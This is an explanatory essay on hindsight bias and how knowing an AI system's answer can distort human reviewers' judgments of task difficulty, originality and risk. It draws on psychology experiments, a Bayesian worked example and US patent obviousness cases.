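# Hindsight bias in human evaluation of AI-generated solutions and what it means for oversight

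## What is hindsight bias, and where does it enter the review of AI answers?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge something as more predictable, obvious or easy than it was because you already know the answer or outcome. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, using historical events, general-knowledge questions, medical diagnoses and court cases. It can affect reviews of AI systems' work because reviewers usually see the answer before they judge anything else about the work.

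Suppose a company's database has been losing customer records now and then for a month, and an AI system finds that two write operations sometimes run in the wrong order. An engineer reads the three-line fix, tests it and confirms that it works. She then has to record for the company's files how hard the problem was for a skilled person, how original the solution is, and how risky it was to let the AI system work on a live database. All three questions concern a time when nobody knew the cause or whether something would go wrong. But she can now see the two operations side by side and finds it difficult to imagine overlooking them, and she knows that nothing went wrong.

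### Fischhoff's experiments

The founding experiments date from 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original article, describes three of them, all with students in Israel. In the first, participants read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, with four possible outcomes listed below it. One passage was about the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave, and they fought on mountain ground that suited them, while the older British commanders were used to war in the plains.

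A foresight group, which was not told how the war ended, assigned probabilities totaling 100% to the four possible outcomes. Four hindsight groups read the same passage with an added sentence stating how the war had ended, then estimated the same probabilities. Each hindsight group read a different ending, so three of the four read a false one. Each group had 20 members.

| Outcome | Estimate of the foresight group | Estimate of the group that read that this outcome had happened |
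|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The jump of 23.4 percentage points for a British victory was the largest Fischhoff found. He made 24 such comparisons, which also covered a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, and the average rise was 10.8 points. The estimate rose in all 24, whether the reported outcome was true or false. Being told that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the effect was stronger for outcomes that the foresight group had thought improbable.

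Participants also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one of the two groups of students who read about the war, those who did not know the ending rated this fact 4.28, compared with 5.78 among those who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. So the ending also affected which parts of the story seemed to matter.

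Part of this rise may be legitimate learning, as Fischhoff conceded, since a British victory is some evidence about how such wars go. Learning is a less plausible explanation for the results of his second experiment, in which he gave 80 students the passages with an ending attached and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average, not significantly less than the increase in the first experiment. The effect varied between passages. In the Gurkha passage, the estimate for a British victory hardly moved (29.4% in foresight, 29.8% in hindsight), which Fischhoff attributed to sampling error.

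In the last experiment, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the ending had answered. They overestimated the others' foresight by an average of 8.7 points. The engineer faces a similar task when she estimates how hard the database fault was for colleagues who had not seen the fix.

Fischhoff considered several explanations and favoured the idea that people immediately and unknowingly absorb an outcome into everything else they know about the event, and so have no earlier state of mind to go back to. He also suggested that people who know the ending reason backwards from it, and compared this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where one might have got lost. The comparison fits the three-line fix rather well, because someone who starts from the two write operations doesn't see the false leads that took up a month.

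### Two experimental designs

Fischhoff's method compares separate groups. In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) call it the hypothetical design, because the hindsight group has to answer as if it did not know the outcome. The alternative is the memory design, in which the same people give an estimate, learn the outcome and then try to recall their estimate. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used it in 1972, when President Nixon was about to visit China and the Soviet Union. Students estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they remembered having given higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had occurred, and lower ones to the events that had not.

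Hindsight bias also occurs with plain facts. *Hindsight Bias* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007), an overview of three decades of research, mentions people who learned that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres high and then recalled their earlier guesses as closer to 300 than they had been. The bias also affects how people remember their opinions of themselves. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 participants recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories had shifted towards their actual performance.

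The memory design can show an error in a single person because it compares their recalled estimate with a written record of the original. The hypothetical design needs no such record, but it can show only a difference between group averages, not which members of the hindsight group were wrong. An engineer who sees the fix before forming any view of the problem is like a member of the hindsight group, because she has no earlier estimate that she could misremember or that her employer could check her against.

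### Three components

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias, which researchers long treated as one thing, into three components. Memory distortion is a false recollection of one's earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that the event had to turn out as it did, and foreseeability is the belief that one knew or could have known that it would. In the database case, an engineer who had doubted that the AI system would find the fault might later remember giving it a fair chance. She might also think that any competent search was bound to find those two operations, or that she would soon have found them herself.

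Roese and Vohs picture these as levels, with foreseeability building on inevitability and inevitability on memory, though they call the evidence for this arrangement sparse. Later results fit it poorly. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, measured all three in the same people. Recalled expectations moved towards the outcome, as usual, but ratings of inevitability and foreseeability fell once people knew what had happened. A person can therefore misremember a forecast and still find the event surprising. So a reviewer who says "I didn't see that coming" may still be biased in her other judgments, and a study of one component is weak evidence about the others.

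### How large the effect is

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give the best general estimates of the size of hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found a standardised difference (d) of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. The two estimates are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size.

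The statistic d expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that the average member of the hindsight group gives a higher estimate than about 65% of the foresight group, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The two groups' estimates mostly overlap, so the effect is easy to miss in any one person. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also calculated what share of people would decide differently because of the bias. The range started at zero, and its maximum was between 7 and 27%, depending on the task and the kind of outcome.

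That is modest, but averaging a thousand ratings does not remove a small error that nearly always points the same way. Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, which have one short factual answer, and many test questions for AI systems are more like those than like questions about a war in Nepal. Both also predate today's AI systems, so it is an inference that the larger effects apply to reviews of AI answers. The average effect may also be somewhat high, because only 12 of the 95 studies in the later meta-analysis were unpublished, and studies that find nothing are less likely to reach a journal.

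Attempts to repeat the original work have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which participants were told to ignore the ending. They found an average d of 0.60 among 890 participants, well above the meta-analytic figures. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, the same team repeated a 1977 study by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff on how people judge research results, and found a d of 0.40 among 608 participants.

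However, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between foresight and hindsight. Their pooled effect across all comparisons was d = 0.12, with a printed confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. That interval is not centred on 0.12, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint. The other failure in the atlas, a 2024 work by Pinto, also links the bias to symptoms of depression and reports its main result in almost the same words, so it may well describe the same data. On balance, the bias looks real but variable. It seems to appear less reliably than its fame suggests when people read short passages about remote events in which they have no stake.

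### Related errors

Several other biases can affect the same reviewer, and writers often run them together with hindsight bias.

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. Unlike hindsight bias, which changes how probable people think an outcome was, it can affect their judgment even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, separated the two by telling participants the odds. Participants read about a physician who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this with 692 people and found a large effect, even among those who said that outcomes should not count. The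 engineer could know the exact chance of damage to the live database and still approve of taking the risk because no damage occurred.

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when estimating what others know or can do. The term comes from Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber's *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, which found that better-informed traders could not ignore their private information even when doing so would have made them money, and that market forces removed only about half of the effect. Unlike hindsight bias, the curse of knowledge always concerns other people and requires no event or outcome, so a teacher who has known algebra for thirty years can have it. The two overlap, however, as Fischhoff's experiment on guessing other students' answers fits both descriptions, and *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes researchers studying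 the curse of knowledge with the same two designs used for hindsight bias.

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or answer on later judgments. An anchor can have this effect even when it is false or uninformative, whereas hindsight bias starts from something a person believes is true. Fischhoff thought anchoring might partly explain hindsight bias, since people may begin at 100% for the reported outcome and adjust downwards too little. Anchoring is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur found in 2023 that people's memories of their estimates shifted even when they had learned only the values of other objects of the same kind, and so had no correct answer to anchor on. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to replicate that work.

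Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough attention to evidence against it, which is a mistake about whether the output is right. Hindsight bias is a mistake about the situation before the output arrived, and it can occur even when the output is right.

Confirmation bias means favouring evidence that supports what one already believes. The belief can be about anything, and the bias can operate before any outcome is known. *Complexity in simulation-based education* places hindsight bias in a wider family of errors in which people stress the factors that support a known outcome and play down the rest. The shifting relevance ratings in the Gurkha experiment are an example of the overlap between hindsight bias and confirmation bias.

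### Where the bias enters the review of AI

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people, or weaker AI systems, check AI systems more capable than they are. In one method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. In another, an AI system writes a critique that a person reads next to the answer. Capability evaluations test what an AI system can do, and evaluators often interpret the results by how hard the tasks are for people, such as how many hours a skilled person would need. Both scalable oversight and capability evaluations rely at some point on someone's judgment of a task, and that person can often see the solution. If reviewers then rate the tasks as easier than they were, evaluators will credit the system with less ability than it has. Reviewers may also misjudge risk, deciding after an uneventful run that the danger was never serious, or after a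 harmful one that anybody should have foreseen it.

Hindsight bias can affect only some of the judgments in a review. To judge whether an answer is correct, the engineer has to examine it. She needs the three lines of code, the test results and the logs, and more information generally helps her. Seeing an answer can also mislead a checker about its correctness, as experiments on people who check AI output have explored, but this happens through other routes, such as automation bias. Hindsight bias can enter when she judges how hard the problem was, how original the solution is or how risky the attempt was, because these questions concern the situation before the answer existed and she has to set the answer aside to judge them. Patent examiners face the same difficulty when they ask whether an invention would have been obvious before anyone had made it. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years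 of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), lists patent evaluation among the practical problems in which researchers have implicated the bias.

Reviews tend to mix the two kinds of judgment, sometimes within a few words. If the engineer writes "correct, but routine", she has tested whether the fix is correct. She has not tested whether it is routine, which is a claim about what engineers who had not seen the fix would have done.

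## Does a known answer make a problem look easier than it was, and is that an error?

When the engineer calls the database fix "routine", she may be right. One would have to give the same fault to engineers who had not seen the fix and count how many found it. That takes a lot of work for a database fault but little for small puzzles, and psychologists have done it with anagrams, blurred photographs and trivia questions. Some people attempt the puzzles unaided, which measures how hard each one is. Others see the answers and then judge how hard the puzzles are for people who haven't seen them.

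### Anagrams

In 1996 the psychologists Colleen Kelley and Larry Jacoby asked people to solve anagrams and rate how difficult each would be for others. The participants had earlier read a list of words that included some of the solutions. They tended to rate the anagrams with those solutions as easier, although the others would not have read the list.

Nussinson and Koriat (2008), in *Correcting experience-based judgments*, extended the method with 48 American students in Haifa. The students read 44 five-letter words for two seconds each, then attempted 88 anagrams, half of which had solutions from the list. Each anagram was a word with one letter moved, so PLANT could become LANPT. After finding the solution, or hearing it from the experimenter after 20 seconds, they marked on a line how hard they thought the anagram would be for other students. They solved 92% of the anagrams of listed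 words, with a median solving time of 2.5 seconds, and 85% of the others, with a median of 4.3 seconds.

The students knew the solution to every anagram by the time they rated it. They differed only in whether they had read that solution in a list a few minutes earlier, and the researchers rotated the lists so that each solution appeared for some students but not others. Reading the list does not make an anagram easier for other people, so a lower rating for that reason is a mistake.

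The researchers told one group of students about the list and asked them not to let it influence their ratings. These students corrected their ratings. But after each rating, they solved a second anagram of equal measured difficulty, whose solution was never on the list. They then had about three seconds to say which of the two would be harder for others. Their quick choices showed that the anagrams whose solutions were on the list still felt easier to them.

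Nussinson and Koriat explain this as two steps. A feeling of ease forms automatically, and people then base a judgment on it. They can adjust the judgment but not the feeling. They will adjust only if they know what has influenced them, believe that it misleads, want to be accurate, and have enough time and attention. Even then, they may not know which judgments to adjust. The informed students recognised only 71% of the solutions they had read, and thought they recognised 22% of those they had not. A reviewer with a long queue of AI answers may well run short of time and attention, and would then judge by the feeling of ease.

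### Blurred photographs

The anagram raters had all reached the solution before they judged. *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, 2012), a study from the California Institute of Technology, compared people who knew the answer with people who did not. In it, 97 "performers" watched blurred photographs sharpen for between 2 and 26 seconds without becoming fully clear. They then rated how likely each photo was to contain a person, which half of the photos did.

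Three groups of 20 evaluators watched the same blurred photos and estimated what proportion of performers had said there was a person. One group saw the clear photo first, another read a statement on whether the photo contained a person, and a control group got no help. Evaluators could earn up to $10 extra for accurate estimates, so they had a reason to set their knowledge aside.

| What evaluators received before the blurred photo | How much higher their estimates were when the photo did contain a person |
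|---|---|
| The clear photo | 35 percentage points |
| A written statement | 18 percentage points |
| Nothing | 8 percentage points |

The figures compare photos that equal shares of performers had judged to contain a person, so evaluators' estimates should have differed very little if knowing the answer had no influence. Some of the 35-point gap may not be error, however. An evaluator who is unsure how hard a photo was can reasonably lean towards the rate at which performers usually report a person, which is higher for photos that contain one than for empty scenes. The average bias is a safer guide to the error, and in a later experiment with the same task it was about 7 or 8 percentage points for photos that contained a person.

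The results also resemble those of a very different study, in which people recalled their own forecasts about Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Wu and colleagues compared that study's data with their estimates of what strangers could see in a blurred image, and the two sets followed much the same pattern.

To find out what the evaluators were doing differently, the researchers then tracked the eyes of 31 new performers and 19 new evaluators and measured how closely the two groups' gaze patterns matched on each photo. They took the amount of bias for each photo from the first experiment, so that no one's gaze was compared with their own answers. Among photos with people, the quarter with the poorest match had produced significantly more bias than the quarter with the best match. The 95% interval for the typical bias was 10 to 17 percentage points for the poorest matches and 2 to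 10 points for the best. Photos without people showed no significant difference, perhaps because someone who knows where a person is will look there, but has no such spot to look at in an empty scene.

Some other feature of the photos could have caused that correlation, so in a third experiment the researchers changed what the evaluators attended to. Thirty-four evaluators did half of the task as before and the other half with moving dots on the photo that marked where performers had looked. For photos with people, their average bias fell from 6.7 to 3.2 percentage points. But it also fell among 37 evaluators who never saw the dots, from 7.9 to 6.3 points, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The dots did reduce the typical size of the errors significantly more than practice alone. They seem to have helped evaluators work out which photos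 had given the performers trouble, but it is uncertain whether they reduced the bias itself. Caltech's announcement of the results said the technique successfully reduces hindsight bias, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

### Trivia questions

Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, used 40 trivia questions that 100 students had already answered without help. On average, 44% of those students knew the answer, ranging from 2% to 89% across questions. In the first experiment, 131 other students answered each question, saw the correct answer, and estimated what percentage of people would know it without having studied it. They went through the set three times.

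| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions participants answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Average estimate of how many others would know | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Correlation between estimates and measured difficulty | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The average overestimate grew from 9 to 12 percentage points. Tullis and Feder counted misspelled answers as wrong, which lowered the measured success rate. This may account for some of the 9 points in the first round, but it can't explain why the overestimate then grew.

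In a second experiment, participants saw the correct answers to only half of the questions. Their overestimates grew across rounds for those questions and stayed about the same for the others. But seeing the answers also helped participants tell hard questions from easy ones. This makes sense, because a famous name suggests an easier question than an obscure name does. So people who know the answers may rank problems by difficulty more accurately while still judging them too easy overall. If the same is true of people who review AI work, a reviewer who has read the solutions to twenty programming tasks might rank the tasks sensibly and still underestimate how many hours each would take a skilled person. Exam setters who rate questions with the answer key in front of them are in a similar position.

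### Why a known answer has this effect

One explanation is fluency, the ease with which people process something or bring it to mind. Having seen an answer before makes a problem feel easy, and people mistake that ease for a property of the problem. Roese and Vohs include this among the causes of hindsight bias. It fits the anagram results particularly well, since the students solved the anagrams from the list faster and corrected for this only after they were told why.

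Bernstein, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Fluency misattribution and auditory hindsight bias*, tested the idea with spoken words distorted to be hard to make out. Participants first heard clear versions of some of the words one, three or six times. Later they estimated what percentage of their peers could identify each distorted word, and some participants heard the clear word just before estimating.

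Without a late reminder, the early repetitions affected estimates, but after a reminder, estimates were about the same however often participants had heard the word earlier. If the repetitions and the reminder worked separately, their effects should have added up. Bernstein and colleagues inferred that both work through fluency, and that the reminder supplies so much of it that the repetitions add nothing. They contrast this with an explanation based on surprise at the right answer, which predicts no interaction between the two effects. The evidence is indirect, because estimates already near their natural limit could produce a similar pattern.

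Familiarity can make a question look easier even when people don't know the answer. In *A ‘curse of knowledge’ in the absence of knowledge?*, Birch, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues (2017) showed people obscure facts and later asked how many of their peers would know them. Participants gave higher estimates for facts they had seen before than for new ones, even when they had seen only the question.

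Fluency does not explain everything, because someone who knows the answer also finds it hard to reproduce the search that came before it. Fischhoff compared this difficulty to solving a maze from the exit. In the photo experiment, evaluators who had seen the clear picture knew where to look from the start. Those who had only read that there was a person still had to find one in the blur, and probably made several wrong guesses on the way, as the performers had. Their estimates showed about half the gap seen among evaluators who had viewed the clear picture.

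Tullis and Feder's related explanation is that learning the answers makes people's own performance a much less useful guide to how others will do. Before people know the answers, their success and speed are a fair guide. Afterwards, they answer nearly everything quickly and correctly. Participants relied on their own performance less as they learned, but had nothing better to use instead. In the last experiment, with 352 students, some estimated a question's difficulty without first having to answer it. They relied less on their own experience than the rest, but were no better at telling hard questions from easy ones.

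Tullis and Feder conclude that missing information is to blame, not people relying too heavily on their own experience. Their figures from that experiment suggest that both contribute. The weight participants gave their own experience should have matched its actual value as a guide, but it was 0.55 against 0.34 for those who answered first and 0.48 against 0.35 for those who estimated first.

Economists have described the result without settling on a cause. *Information Projection* (Madarász, 2012) formally models people who overestimate how much others share their information, and applies the model to evaluators who learn something only after the event. *Biases of Others* (Madarász, Danz and Wang, 2014) then tested the idea with better-informed principals and less-informed agents. The principals exaggerated how far the agents should act as if they had the extra information, and the agents'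 choice of payment scheme showed that they expected this.

### The objection that hindsight is evidence

Judging a problem to be easier after seeing it solved can be reasonable, though this account has so far treated any such shift as suspect. The fact that someone solved the problem is some evidence that it was easy, and a reviewer who ignored that would be discarding information. Several writers have argued that much of what psychologists call hindsight bias is sensible reasoning of this kind. Lunney and Johnson have raised a related objection about patents.

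*Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) makes the argument about courts. A jury learns that a product injured someone and has to decide whether the manufacturer knew it was dangerous. The injury is evidence that the product was dangerous, and a manufacturer is usually in a position to know its own product's dangers. So the jury should think it more likely than before that the manufacturer knew. Sanchirico calls this the "rational twin" of hindsight bias. It requires that the person being judged may have been in a position to know, and can't or won't fully reveal what they knew.

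He illustrates it with two urns of 100 balls each, one with 75 red and 25 black balls and the other with the colours reversed. An experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin. One group sees the experimenter draw a ball from it and put it back, while a second group waits outside. The second group should think it 50% likely that the first group saw a red ball. Then the experimenter draws another ball in front of both groups, and it is red. The urn is now 75% likely to be the mostly red one, so the chance that the earlier ball was red rises to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. The second group is therefore right to use the later draw to revise its estimate of what the first group knew earlier.

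Hedden goes further in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, arguing that hindsight bias is often rational. He defines it as raising your estimate of how strongly the earlier evidence supported a hypothesis once you learn that the hypothesis is true. His first reason is that outsiders rarely have all the evidence that people had at the time. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so the truth of the hypothesis suggests that the missing evidence supported it. His second reason is that even someone who has all the evidence can be unsure what it shows.

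For the second reason, Hedden imagines a person who has raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two versions of a formula is correct. One version gives a 99.9% chance of cancer after exposure, and the other gives 0.1%. If an exposed person then develops the cancer, the first version becomes much more likely to be correct. Hedden also relies on a theorem of probability that if A makes B more likely, then B makes A more likely. So if learning that the evidence strongly supports *H* should raise your confidence in *H*, learning *H* should raise your confidence that the evidence strongly supports it.

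There is less agreement about judgments of one's own earlier opinion. Sanchirico thinks it plainly irrational to use an outcome when judging what you would have thought without it. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a blog post, defends even this, arguing that people are often unsure how confident they were, and that anyone who trusts their own judgment should suspect that it leaned toward the correct answer. One reader objected that a later event could not alter the earlier probability, which was fixed. That is true, but the event can still change your estimate of what that probability was. The defence therefore applies only if you didn't write the probability down at the time.

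Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias*, reads Hedden as arguing that the empirical evidence for hindsight bias is largely misguided. The experiments that measured difficulty hold up fairly well against that charge. In the anagram experiment, a word's presence on the list was no evidence of how hard its anagram was. Tullis and Feder's participants raised their estimates between the first round and the third, although seeing the same answer a third time gave them no new information about what other people know. Using an answer rationally should also make estimates more accurate on average, but people in both the photo and trivia experiments overestimated others' success.

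Hedden concedes that people may shift their opinions further than the evidence warrants, so his argument is compatible with the experiments. The question is how large a shift is justified.

### How much should a success change the estimate?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in response to evidence, gives an answer. Suppose that before anyone has tried a problem, a reviewer thinks it has a 0.3 chance of being easy for a skilled person and a 0.7 chance of being hard. A human expert has a 0.8 chance of solving an easy problem and a 0.1 chance of solving a hard one. All the numbers in this example are invented.

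If the expert succeeds, there are two ways it could have happened. The problem was easy and the expert solved it (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24), or it was hard and the expert solved it anyway (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07). The chance that it was easy is the first as a share of both:

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07) ≈ 0.77

The reviewer should therefore move from 0.3 to about 0.77. That is a large shift towards "easy", and it contains no error.

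Now suppose that a strong AI system solved the problem. It solves easy problems with a chance of 0.99 and hard ones with a chance of 0.9, so the same calculation gives:

0.297 / (0.297 + 0.63) ≈ 0.32

The AI's success should hardly change the reviewer's estimate of how hard the problem was, because the AI would probably have solved it whether it was easy or hard. The strength of this evidence depends on the ratio of the solver's success rate on easy problems to its success rate on hard ones, which is 8 for the expert and only 1.1 for the AI.

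| Solver | Chance the problem was easy, after a success | Chance the problem was easy, after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Strong AI system | 0.32 | 0.04 |

A reviewer who treats the AI's success like a person's will move from 0.3 to 0.77 when the justified figure is 0.32. Her error is the 0.45 between 0.32 and 0.77, since the move from 0.3 to 0.32 was legitimate. The same definition covers errors with other causes. If she knows the AI is strong but settles on 0.5 because the solution feels familiar, her error is 0.18.

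Sanchirico's first condition explains why an AI's success is such weak evidence of how hard a problem is for people. A jury can infer how dangerous a product was from what its manufacturer knew only if that knowledge depended on the danger. Likewise, an AI's success is informative about difficulty for people only to the extent that the AI struggles where people do. Sanchirico also warned that hindsight bias might do some good where people update too little, by making up part of the difference, but a strong AI's success calls for very little updating in the first place.

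The database fault is more complicated because people had already spent a month looking for the cause. Suppose, for simplicity, that one expert had tried and failed. By the same rule, that failure lowers the chance that the fault was easy from 0.3 to about 0.09, and the AI's later success leaves it there. An engineer who treats the AI's success as equally strong evidence of an easy fault as a human expert's success would put the chance at 0.43. The calculation assumes that the two attempts are independent once the difficulty is fixed. Real attempts may not be, but she would have to be very wrong about that before "routine" became the more likely description.

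She may also have good reasons, not included in these figures, to revise her estimate. The fix itself is evidence, just as the trivia answers were. If it uses a check that every textbook recommends for this kind of fault, the fault was probably easier than a month of failure suggests. The length of the fix is a poorer guide to difficulty, because a three-line fix can take a month to find.

The justified estimate depends heavily on how often the AI solves hard problems. If it solved only 30% of them instead of 90%, its success would raise the probability that a problem was easy to 0.59, and a reviewer who said 0.77 would be much less wrong. If it solved every problem, its success would give no information about difficulty, so the estimate should stay at 0.3. A reviewer who keeps interpreting an AI's successes as she would a colleague's will therefore make larger errors as the AI gets better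 at hard problems.

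## Does a known solution look less inventive?

The engineer also has to record how original the AI system's fix is. Courts and patent offices have faced a similar question for more than a century. In the United States, an invention can be patented only if it is new, useful, and would not have been obvious at the relevant date to a person of ordinary skill in the field. The reasoning is that people would make obvious improvements anyway, so a patent on one restricts everyone else and gives the public nothing extra.

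Patent law is the closest test of how knowing a solution affects judgments of its originality, because examiners, judges and jurors nearly always have the solution in front of them when they decide whether it was obvious. But unlike the anagram and trivia experiments, the patent experiments did not count how many people found the answer unaided. Much of the argument about them concerns this missing count.

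### What counts as obvious

US patent law treats novelty and obviousness as separate questions, though the word "original" covers both. An invention lacks novelty if a single earlier source, such as a patent or a journal article, already contains every part of it. It is obvious if no single source does so but the step beyond existing knowledge was too small. Someone checking for novelty has to compare the invention with earlier sources, while someone judging obviousness has to set aside what they know of the invention.

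In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court set out a method for deciding whether an invention was obvious. The decision-maker establishes what the earlier sources (the "prior art") contained, how the invention differs from them and how much skill people in the field ordinarily had, and then decides whether the difference was obvious. Karshtedt (2021), in *Nonobviousness*, describes how courts also weigh "secondary considerations", such as the invention's commercial success and other people's failure to find it. The Court has never said how large the difference must be. Mandel, in *The Non-Obvious Problem* (2008), complained that it had decided eight cases on the subject without defining the standard. Two people can therefore disagree about whether an invention was obvious even if neither is biased.

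Hindsight can affect the choice of prior art. The judge Giles Rich suggested picturing the inventor in a workshop with all the earlier documents hanging on the walls. Someone who already knows the invention goes straight to the two or three that matter and overlooks the rest. For example, two earlier products together contained every element of Apple's "slide to unlock" feature. One was a phone that unlocked with the sweep of a finger, and the other was a wall-mounted air conditioner with a slider on its touchscreen. Three judges of the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, thought the case for obviousness was strong. In 2016 the full court disagreed, partly because a phone designer would have had no reason to look at an air conditioner.

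The oldest safeguard is evidence that other people failed to find the solution. *Not So Obvious after All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012) cites an 1897 case about an improvement to the sewing machine. The court admitted that the change now seemed very simple, but it upheld the patent because the manufacturers' many mechanics had missed the change for 20 years and one company then built it into more than nine million machines. The month of failed searching before the AI system found the database fault is the same kind of evidence.

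### Mandel's mock jurors

Judges had long assumed that hindsight distorts these decisions, and the law professor Gregory Mandel was the first to test this by experiment. In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) chose two inventions from real court cases that laypeople could easily understand and whose obviousness seemed open to dispute. One was a baseball marked with finger positions for different pitches, so that players could learn to pitch without individual coaching. The other was a plastic fishing lure with salt mixed in to make it taste salty.

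The participants were law students acting as jurors. They read roughly one page on the field, the prior art and the problem the inventor was working on. The foresight group then said whether a solution would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill. The hindsight group read the same page plus a short description of the invention.

| Invention | Foresight group: "obvious" | Hindsight group: "obvious" |
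|---|---|---|
| Marked baseball | 24% | 76% |
| Salted fishing lure | 23% | 59% |

Lunney and Johnson report these figures. Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016) gives 54% instead of 59% for the lure, so one of the two is presumably an error. The gap is very large either way. If people's readiness to say "obvious" follows a bell curve, a hindsight bias of the average size found in the later meta-analysis (d = 0.39) would have raised the share calling the baseball obvious from 24% to only about 38%. Mandel compared his results with studies of other legal judgments, such as negligence and punitive damages. Hindsight had changed the decisions of between 24 and 34% of mock jurors or judges in those studies, compared with about half for the baseball.

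Participants who had seen an invention and called it obvious were also more confident in their answer than the foresight group, according to 271 Patent Blog's summary of the experiment, *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006).

Another group saw the invention and also read a warning that described hindsight bias and told them to avoid it. Mandel took the wording from model jury instructions. The warning did not significantly reduce the effect. The students in the anagram experiment did correct their ratings after a warning, but they knew exactly what had influenced them. A juror can accept that people exaggerate how obvious things were and still not know how obvious the baseball would have seemed before she saw it, or how far to correct. Such warnings may still help, but any benefit was too small for this experiment to detect.

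### The suggestion test

The Federal Circuit had its own safeguard, the "suggestion test", which treated a combination of earlier ideas as obvious only if something had taught, suggested or motivated people to combine them. A court could not combine the phone and the air conditioner just because both looked relevant once Apple had made its feature. The suggestion could be unwritten and come from the nature of the problem or from what skilled people knew. Critics said the test still let through patents on trivial combinations, and in *KSR v. Teleflex*, KSR asked the Supreme Court to reject it.

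While *KSR v. Teleflex* was pending, Mandel ran further experiments, which he reported in *Patently Non-Obvious II* (Mandel, 2007). Participants read one of two versions of a scenario, one in which the prior art explicitly suggested combining the earlier ideas and one in which it did not. 271 Patent Blog's *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex* (2006) gives the results.

| Prior art | Foresight group: "obvious" | Hindsight group: "obvious" |
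|---|---|---|
| No suggestion to combine | 42% | 71% |
| Explicit suggestion to combine | 49% | 85% |

Some participants who saw the invention also received instructions on the suggestion test. They were no more likely to call the invention non-obvious than those without instructions, whichever version they read. Instructions on the *Graham* method had no significant effect either. In these experiments, the suggestion test neither made jurors too lenient, as KSR claimed, nor protected them from hindsight, as its defenders claimed. Mandel still wanted to keep it for cases where a court could not hide the invention until the jury had ruled on obviousness. He thought it might also help with complex technology, which he had not tested.

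The table also shows that the prior art had little effect. An explicit suggestion to combine two ideas should make the combination more obvious, but it raised the foresight group's figure by only 7 percentage points. Seeing the invention added 29 points in one version and 36 in the other. Some participants may have missed the suggestion, but jurors could also miss such details.

Mandel later pooled the baseball results from his two studies and reported 34% in foresight and 71% in hindsight. The foresight figure was 24% in the first study, so it must have been above 34% in the second. The two foresight groups therefore gave rather different answers after reading the same page, and the 52-point gap between foresight and hindsight in the first study is probably larger than a typical one.

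In *KSR* (2007), the Supreme Court acknowledged that hindsight bias distorts judgments of obviousness, but held that the Federal Circuit had drawn the wrong conclusion from this danger and that the suggestion test could not be a fixed requirement. *A Realistic Approach to the Obviousness of Inventions* describes the test's replacement as a collection of factors for working out what a skilled person would actually have thought of doing. The Federal Circuit still uses a flexible form of the suggestion test.

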